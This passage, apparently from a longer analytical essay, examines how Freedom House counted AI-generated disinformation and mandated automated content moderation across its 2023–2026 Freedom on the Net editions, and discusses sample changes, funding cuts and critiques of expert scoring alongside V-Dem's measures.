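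By the end of the year, the rule on copies was before the courts. LiveLaw, an Indian legal news service, went to the Delhi High Court over two Instagram videos about Supreme Court proceedings that viewers in India could no longer see, and also challenged mandatory automated blocking (LiveLaw, 2026). The court issued notice on 19 November, requiring the other side to respond. Six days later Manu Jain, an official in the youth wing of the opposition Congress party, filed a petition against the same mandate. He alleges that Meta has been restricting posts related to the Congress leader Rahul Gandhi, according to Webindia123's *Youth Congress leader moves Delhi HC against IT rules provision* (2026).

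*India's Opposition Party Takes Meta's Automated Takedowns to Court* (Sinha, 2026) attributes a surge of restrictions on Meta's platforms to the mandate. Both petitioners have an obvious interest in the outcome, and neither case had been decided by early December. Still, these are concrete complaints about the automatic removal of political content, and the BBC example included none.

### What the count leaves out

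Freedom House counts a law whether or not anyone enforces it. Nigeria's code and Vietnam's regulations count equally toward the total, although of the two governments, only Vietnam's is known to have followed up with demands for AI.

The count also does not measure how much content platforms remove. Some figures should exist for at least India, because its 2021 rules require large platforms to publish monthly counts of the links they remove through automated monitoring. Freedom House cites none in the essay.

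The count also excludes censorship that a state carries out itself, because it concerns obligations on social media companies. Russia requires internet providers to install government-made equipment that inspects traffic and blocks websites across the country. The Kremlin has used this equipment against global social media platforms, Ukrainian news sites and domestic criticism of the war. This system would not put Russia among the 22 countries, though another law might.

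The count also excludes rules on what chatbots may say, which Freedom House discusses separately. In China, regulators ordered the technology companies Tencent and Ant Group in February 2023 to keep ChatGPT out of their services, and Apple removed more than 100 similar apps from its Chinese store. Chinese companies that offer their own chatbots must ensure the "truth, accuracy, objectivity, and diversity" of the training data, as the Communist Party defines those terms, and the chatbots' answers must reflect "core socialist values". The regulator had approved 41 suppliers by June 2023, and five chatbots opened to the public that August.

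By then, Vietnamese officials had warned citizens against using ChatGPT, claiming that it smears the state and the ruling party, but Freedom House does not report a Vietnamese law on chatbot output.

Unlike the removal of posts, this kind of control may involve no existing content. When Baidu's chatbot, Ernie, refuses to answer a question about the Tiananmen Square massacre, there is no post to take down and no official has to send a notice. Freedom House also cites early research suggesting that chatbots reproduce the censorship in their training data, so a model could repeat a government's version of events even where no law requires it. Freedom House's own evidence on Chinese chatbots consists of examples, such as refusals to discuss Tiananmen and repeated party claims about Taiwan, with no estimate of how often they occur.

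## Evidence from repeated surveys: the editions of 2024, 2025 and 2026

Freedom House has published three editions of *Freedom on the Net* since 2023, but their main essays give no new total for either AI count. This is probably because the essay has a different theme each year and staff collect figures to suit it. The themes were elections in 2024, fifteen years of internet controls in 2025, and national isolation and age checks in 2026. The missing totals are therefore not evidence that anyone had stopped using AI for disinformation or censorship.

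| Edition | Countries | Share of the world's internet users | Counts concerning AI in the main essay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 70 | 88% | 16 countries where people used generative AI to distort information; 22 that required automated moderation |
| 2024 | 72 | 87% | 11 of 41 countries with new rules or guidance on AI in elections |
| 2025 | 72 | 89% | None |
| 2026 | 38 | 71% | None |

### 2024: elections

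In the year to May 2024, 41 of the 72 countries held or prepared for nationwide elections. Funk, Vesteinsson and Baker (2024), in *The Struggle for Trust Online*, report frequent use of generative AI to create false and misleading content, but do not give the number of countries where it happened. They give the example of Rwanda, where a network of accounts spread AI-generated messages and images in support of President Paul Kagame before the July 2024 election. They do not say who ran the network.

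Other cases from that year would have been harder to classify, and anyone repeating the count would have needed a rule for them. Imran Khan, by then in prison, wrote speeches that an AI avatar delivered at his party's virtual rallies. The Belarusian opposition created an AI-generated candidate, Yas Gaspadar, who could speak freely to voters without risk of arrest. In Indonesia, Prabowo Subianto won the presidency after a campaign that used a cuddly AI avatar to soften his image as a former military commander accused of human rights abuses. All three were attempts to influence public debate, which was enough for inclusion under the key findings of 2023. The body of the 2023 essay required cases to distort information, and it is much less clear that Khan's avatar or Gaspadar did so.

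Funk and colleagues concluded from the available evidence that AI-assisted disinformation had a "minimal impact on electoral outcomes". They also described a major gap in research on detecting these campaigns, and several events widened it. X banned nearly all automated data collection from its site in September 2023, and Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool for following posts on Facebook and Instagram, in August 2024. South Korea's main fact-checking platform suspended its work that month after losing a sponsor. A count that depends on reported incidents could therefore fall even if the number of incidents rose.

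Two figures from the 2024 essay resemble the 2023 counts but measure different things. The first is that pro-government commentators were active in at least 21 of the 41 countries with elections. These commentators did not necessarily use AI, so the figure does not show a rise from the 16 countries counted in 2023. It is closer to the 2023 figure of 47 governments, but that comparison is also poor. The 47 came from all 70 countries surveyed that year, while the 21 leaves out the other 31 countries in the 2024 survey.

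Second, regulators in at least 11 of the 41 countries issued new rules or guidance on generative AI in elections. Most of the examples restrict what campaigns may do. South Korea banned deepfakes in campaign material for the 90 days before a vote, with penalties of up to seven years in prison. Taiwan lets candidates report misleading deepfakes of themselves to platforms, which remove them if technical experts in law enforcement confirm that AI was involved. None of these measures requires platforms to moderate posts automatically, so the count of 11 countries cannot be used to update the earlier count of 22.

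In February 2024, Brazil's Superior Electoral Court ordered platforms to remove certain posts immediately, including any that were "notoriously false" and could undermine the election. Freedom House had counted Nigeria in 2023 because of a 48-hour deadline, so Brazil's rules should easily qualify by the same standard. Funk and colleagues criticise the tight deadlines for encouraging excessive removal, but they do not discuss automation or revise the earlier total.

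### 2025: automated text and a border crisis

The 2025 edition includes a case of political text written with a chatbot, which was missing from the named examples from 2023. Before Ghana's presidential election in December 2024, a network of automated accounts posted messages written with ChatGPT to promote the governing New Patriotic Party. For this case, Vesteinsson and Baker (2025), in *An Uncertain Future for the Global Internet*, rely on disclosures by OpenAI, which do not by themselves show that the party ordered the campaign.

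The essay's other main case followed a terrorist attack in Kashmir in April 2025, when influencers and commenters linked to the governments of India and Pakistan posted waves of inflammatory AI-generated content. Vesteinsson and Baker say the posts drowned out reliable news. This case would add at most two countries to a count, and Pakistan already had a named case in 2023, Khan's video. Pakistan's entry would therefore stay the same despite a large change in the amount of material and the people responsible for it.

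Freedom House also reported in its key findings that the manipulation indicator, question B5, had undergone "the most consistent global decline" of all 21 indicators in 15 years. In the body of the essay, Vesteinsson and Baker write that it had declined more than any other. These are different claims, because an indicator can fall a little every year without falling the most overall. Vesteinsson and Baker give no yearly averages to check either claim against, and they do not explain how they treated countries that joined the survey after 2011, when it covered only 37.

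They attribute the decline mainly to paid commenters, networks of automated accounts and pressure on online media to follow the government's line. Most of these methods are older than generative AI. Accounts probably linked to Bahrain's government attacked supporters of the 2011 protests, and Ethiopia's government was secretly paying bloggers by 2014. AI has made such work cheaper, but the indicator does not measure by how much.

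Freedom House's booklet *An Uncertain Future for the Global Internet* (2025) estimates that 70 percent of internet users live in countries where the authorities deploy pro-government commentators, up from 68 percent two years earlier. *Global Internet Freedom Declines for 15th Consecutive Year* (Iyer and Hendrix, 2025) misreports this as 70 percent of the world's population, which would be about 5.7 billion people. Since about 5.5 billion people are online, the correct figure is roughly 3.9 billion.

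Freedom House's publications give different numbers of countries that declined in 2025. The first PDF and the press release, *Persistent Authoritarian Repression and Backsliding in Democracies Drive 15th Consecutive Year* (2025), give 27, while the later web text gives 28. Both the web text and the press release carry a correction notice, but it concerns only the number of Free countries that improved, changed from two to three. The 28 may be an unannounced correction, since the web text is the later version, but the press release still gave 27 after it was corrected.

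### 2026: laws against AI-generated content

By 2026, Freedom House was writing less about AI as a tool of disinformation and more about laws that govern it. Vesteinsson describes a move from comprehensive regulation to narrow measures on particular problems. The United Kingdom, for example, extended its law on non-consensual sexual images to cover AI tools, and Australia applied its age checks to chatbots that simulate friendship or romance. India combined a rule on labelling AI-generated content with its three-hour removal deadline. The essay reports that 10 of 38 countries had proposed or enacted age-check laws for social media and similar content, but gives no total for laws on AI.

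The clearest example of abuse comes from the Mexican state of San Luis Potosí, which amended its penal code to ban using AI to generate a person's image or voice without authorisation, and intentionally spreading AI-generated disinformation. The law exempts journalism, but on 21 May 2026 state police arrested Eréndira Reyes, who edits the Facebook news page *San Wicho Times*, and her daughter Alejandra Hermosillo, also a journalist, according to CPJ's *Journalists in Mexican state of San Luis Potosí jailed, indicted* (2026). Authorities then indicted them on AI-related charges. PEN International reports in *Mexico* (2026) that the two journalists were among several people detained that day under the amended law.

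The journalists were apparently jailed for reporting on a video in which a local gang accused the governor, Ricardo Gallardo, of corruption. Gallardo said the video was AI-generated. If he was right, Mexico had the kind of case that Freedom House counted in 2023, though the journalists may not have made the video. If he was wrong, he used the existence of deepfakes to discredit real footage, backed by criminal law. In either case, the state jailed people for reporting the news, which neither 2023 count would include. The law punishes individuals for AI-generated content but does not require platforms to automate its removal.

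### Lost funding and fewer countries

The US State Department provided much of the money for *Freedom on the Net* until the government terminated the multiyear grant on 4 March 2025, during a wider freeze on foreign aid. Freedom House continued the project with other funders, including the Dutch foreign ministry, Google and the privacy software company Proton. The report still covered 72 countries that year, but Freedom House had to end its long-standing contracts with researchers, as Vesteinsson told Iyer and Hendrix.

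Freedom House's *Acknowledgements and Sources* credits more than 95 independent researchers for the 2024 edition. The 2025 list has 17 named people and three organisations, plus anonymous experts from four countries. The country reports also became shorter, and Freedom House (2025) labels its report on Mexico "abridged".

In 2026 Freedom House paused coverage of 34 countries. It says in a note that it chose the remaining 38 to represent a range of regions, political systems and internet controls. It gives no reason for the pause, although it asks readers for donations in the same note. *Age Checks, AI Regulation and Censorship Put Internet Freedom Under Pressure* (Hendrix and Jahangir, 2026) attributes the change in method to the funding cuts. Staff now write the country summaries and consult outside experts on only some of them. The cuts plausibly explain the smaller sample too, especially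 since Vesteinsson said in November 2025 that Freedom House was still working out how to deliver the research each year.

The table of contents of the 2026 edition lists no section for the Key Internet Controls, which had gone from nine items to six in 2025. Freedom House has not announced that it dropped them, but the main essay also omits the usual total of governments that use paid or covert commentators. The 2023 count of 47 such governments therefore has no obvious counterpart in 2026.

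Compiling an independent count has also become harder. The 2024 web page offers a spreadsheet of data for the essay and graphics, which is the most likely place to find an AI count missing from the essay. Readers must ask Freedom House for the data behind the 2025 and 2026 editions, and the abridged country reports contain less text to search.

### Comparing different numbers of countries

If Freedom House had repeated its counts in 2026, the smaller sample would have made the totals misleading. The 16 countries counted in 2023 were 23 percent of that year's sample. If Freedom House had found AI-generated disinformation in 12 of the 38 countries in the 2026 sample, the count would have fallen by a quarter, but the share would have risen to 32 percent.

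Freedom House reported that internet freedom declined in 28 of the 72 countries covered in its 2025 edition (39 percent) and in 16 of the 38 covered in its 2026 edition (42 percent). The number of countries with declines fell sharply, but their share rose slightly.

Percentages do not solve the problem, because Freedom House did not choose the 38 countries at random. Those countries have about 71 percent of the world's internet users, according to Vesteinsson's presentation in *Freedom House Charts 'Seismic Shifts' on the Global Internet* (Hendrix, 2026). The sample therefore lost almost half its countries but only about a fifth of its users, so the paused countries are mostly smaller ones. Large countries probably have more people making political deepfakes and more fact-checkers looking for them, so a higher share in 2026 could be due entirely to which countries stayed in the sample.

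A fair comparison would use only countries that appear in both editions. Among those countries, a total of 12 would be an increase if 10 of the original 16 were still in the survey, but a decrease if 14 were. Dropping countries also affects rankings. Iceland led the 2025 table with 94 points, ahead of Estonia with 91, and in 2026 Estonia was first. If Iceland is among the paused countries, Estonia could have moved up without a higher score.

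### Using the scores instead

Freedom House's scores are a poor substitute for the missing series, even though it has asked its 21 questions throughout these editions. The total score mostly reflects other things. Kenya, for example, lost six points in 2025, the most of any country, after a seven-hour internet shutdown and hundreds of arrests.

The manipulation indicator is closer to the subject, but it covers manipulation by any method, so a country's score may not change if its government replaces paid writers with software. A country that already has zero points cannot lose more, however much AI-generated propaganda its rulers produce. The survey has no comparable question for the 22-country count.

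### Disputes about expert scoring

Scores of this kind also depend on people applying the same standard year after year. In *Measuring Democratic Backsliding*, Andrew Little and Anne Meng (2024) questioned whether experts who rate democracy do this. They compared expert ratings, including *Freedom in the World*, with facts that need less judgement, such as how often ruling parties lose elections. The ratings showed a worldwide decline over the previous decade, but the more factual measures showed hardly any. This may be because experts had become more pessimistic, perhaps due to heavy news coverage of threats to democracy. Little and Meng did not claim to have proved this, and they allowed that leaders may have turned to subtler methods that the factual measures miss.

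Carl Henrik Knutsen and colleagues (2024), who work on the rival V-Dem ratings, replied in *Conceptual and Measurement Issues in Assessing Democratic Backsliding* that the supposedly objective measures also involve judgement and cover only part of what democracy means. For example, a ruler can jail critics and still lose an election. They looked for growing pessimism among V-Dem's own experts and found little sign of it.

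The reply is persuasive for democracy in general, but the manipulation indicator is more vulnerable to this kind of drift than most. Covert propaganda is harder to detect than a shutdown, and far more people were looking for it after 2016 than in 2011, so some of the 15-year decline may reflect better detection. However, Freedom House does raise scores when it sees less manipulation, as it did for Angola and Zimbabwe in 2025. The switch to summaries written by staff adds another risk, because a change of raters can alter a country's score even when conditions there have stayed the same.

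Other critics suspect a bias towards the United States and its allies. Nils Steiner (2016), in *Comparing Freedom House Democracy Scores to Alternative Indices and Testing for Political Bias*, checked whether a country's ties to the United States explained differences between its Freedom House rating and its ratings in other indices. He found a substantial bias in favour of US allies before 1988, but weaker and less consistent evidence for later years. He studied *Freedom in the World*; *Freedom on the Net* began long after 1988. In 2025 Freedom House lowered the scores of the United States and Germany by three points each, but their scores could still have been too high before the cut.

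India's government objected when *Freedom in the World* downgraded the country from Free to Partly Free in 2021, calling the report "misleading, incorrect and misplaced". Its reply on internet shutdowns mostly defended them as a lawful way to keep order, which is a disagreement more about values than facts. In *Why India Does Poorly on Global Perception Indices* (2022), Sanjeev Sanyal and Aakanksha Arora, who advised the prime minister on economics, complained more generally that such ratings rest on the opinions of a few unidentified experts. Freedom House has good reason to withhold the names of researchers who could face reprisals, and its full country reports let readers check the evidence behind a score without knowing who wrote it, though that defence is weaker when the reports are abridged.

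### V-Dem's measures of disinformation and censorship

Data from V-Dem (Varieties of Democracy), a research project at the University of Gothenburg, are better suited to showing a trend. Its Digital Society indicators cover nearly every country and go back to 2000. Experts rate how often a government and its agents use social media to spread misleading views or false information among the country's own population, on a five-point scale from "never, or almost never" to "extremely often". Separate questions cover political parties and foreign governments. V-Dem's questions would therefore distinguish between Venezuelan state media, American campaigns and pro-Beijing accounts, which the 16-country count groups together.

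V-Dem also asks how much governments censor political content on social media in practice, and how much they filter the internet. The 22-country count covers only legal requirements, and a country could have a strict law and little censorship, or the reverse. Neither V-Dem question distinguishes removal by software from removal by people, and V-Dem's disinformation questions do not cover AI. A rise in government disinformation after 2022 would fit with growing use of generative AI but could have other causes.

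V-Dem normally uses several experts for each question and combines their answers with a statistical model that adjusts for some being stricter than others. The model can correct for one unusually harsh expert, but if all of them became harsher at the same time, the effect would be hard to distinguish from a real decline in conditions. V-Dem also publishes a margin of uncertainty with each estimate, which Freedom House does not do for its scores.
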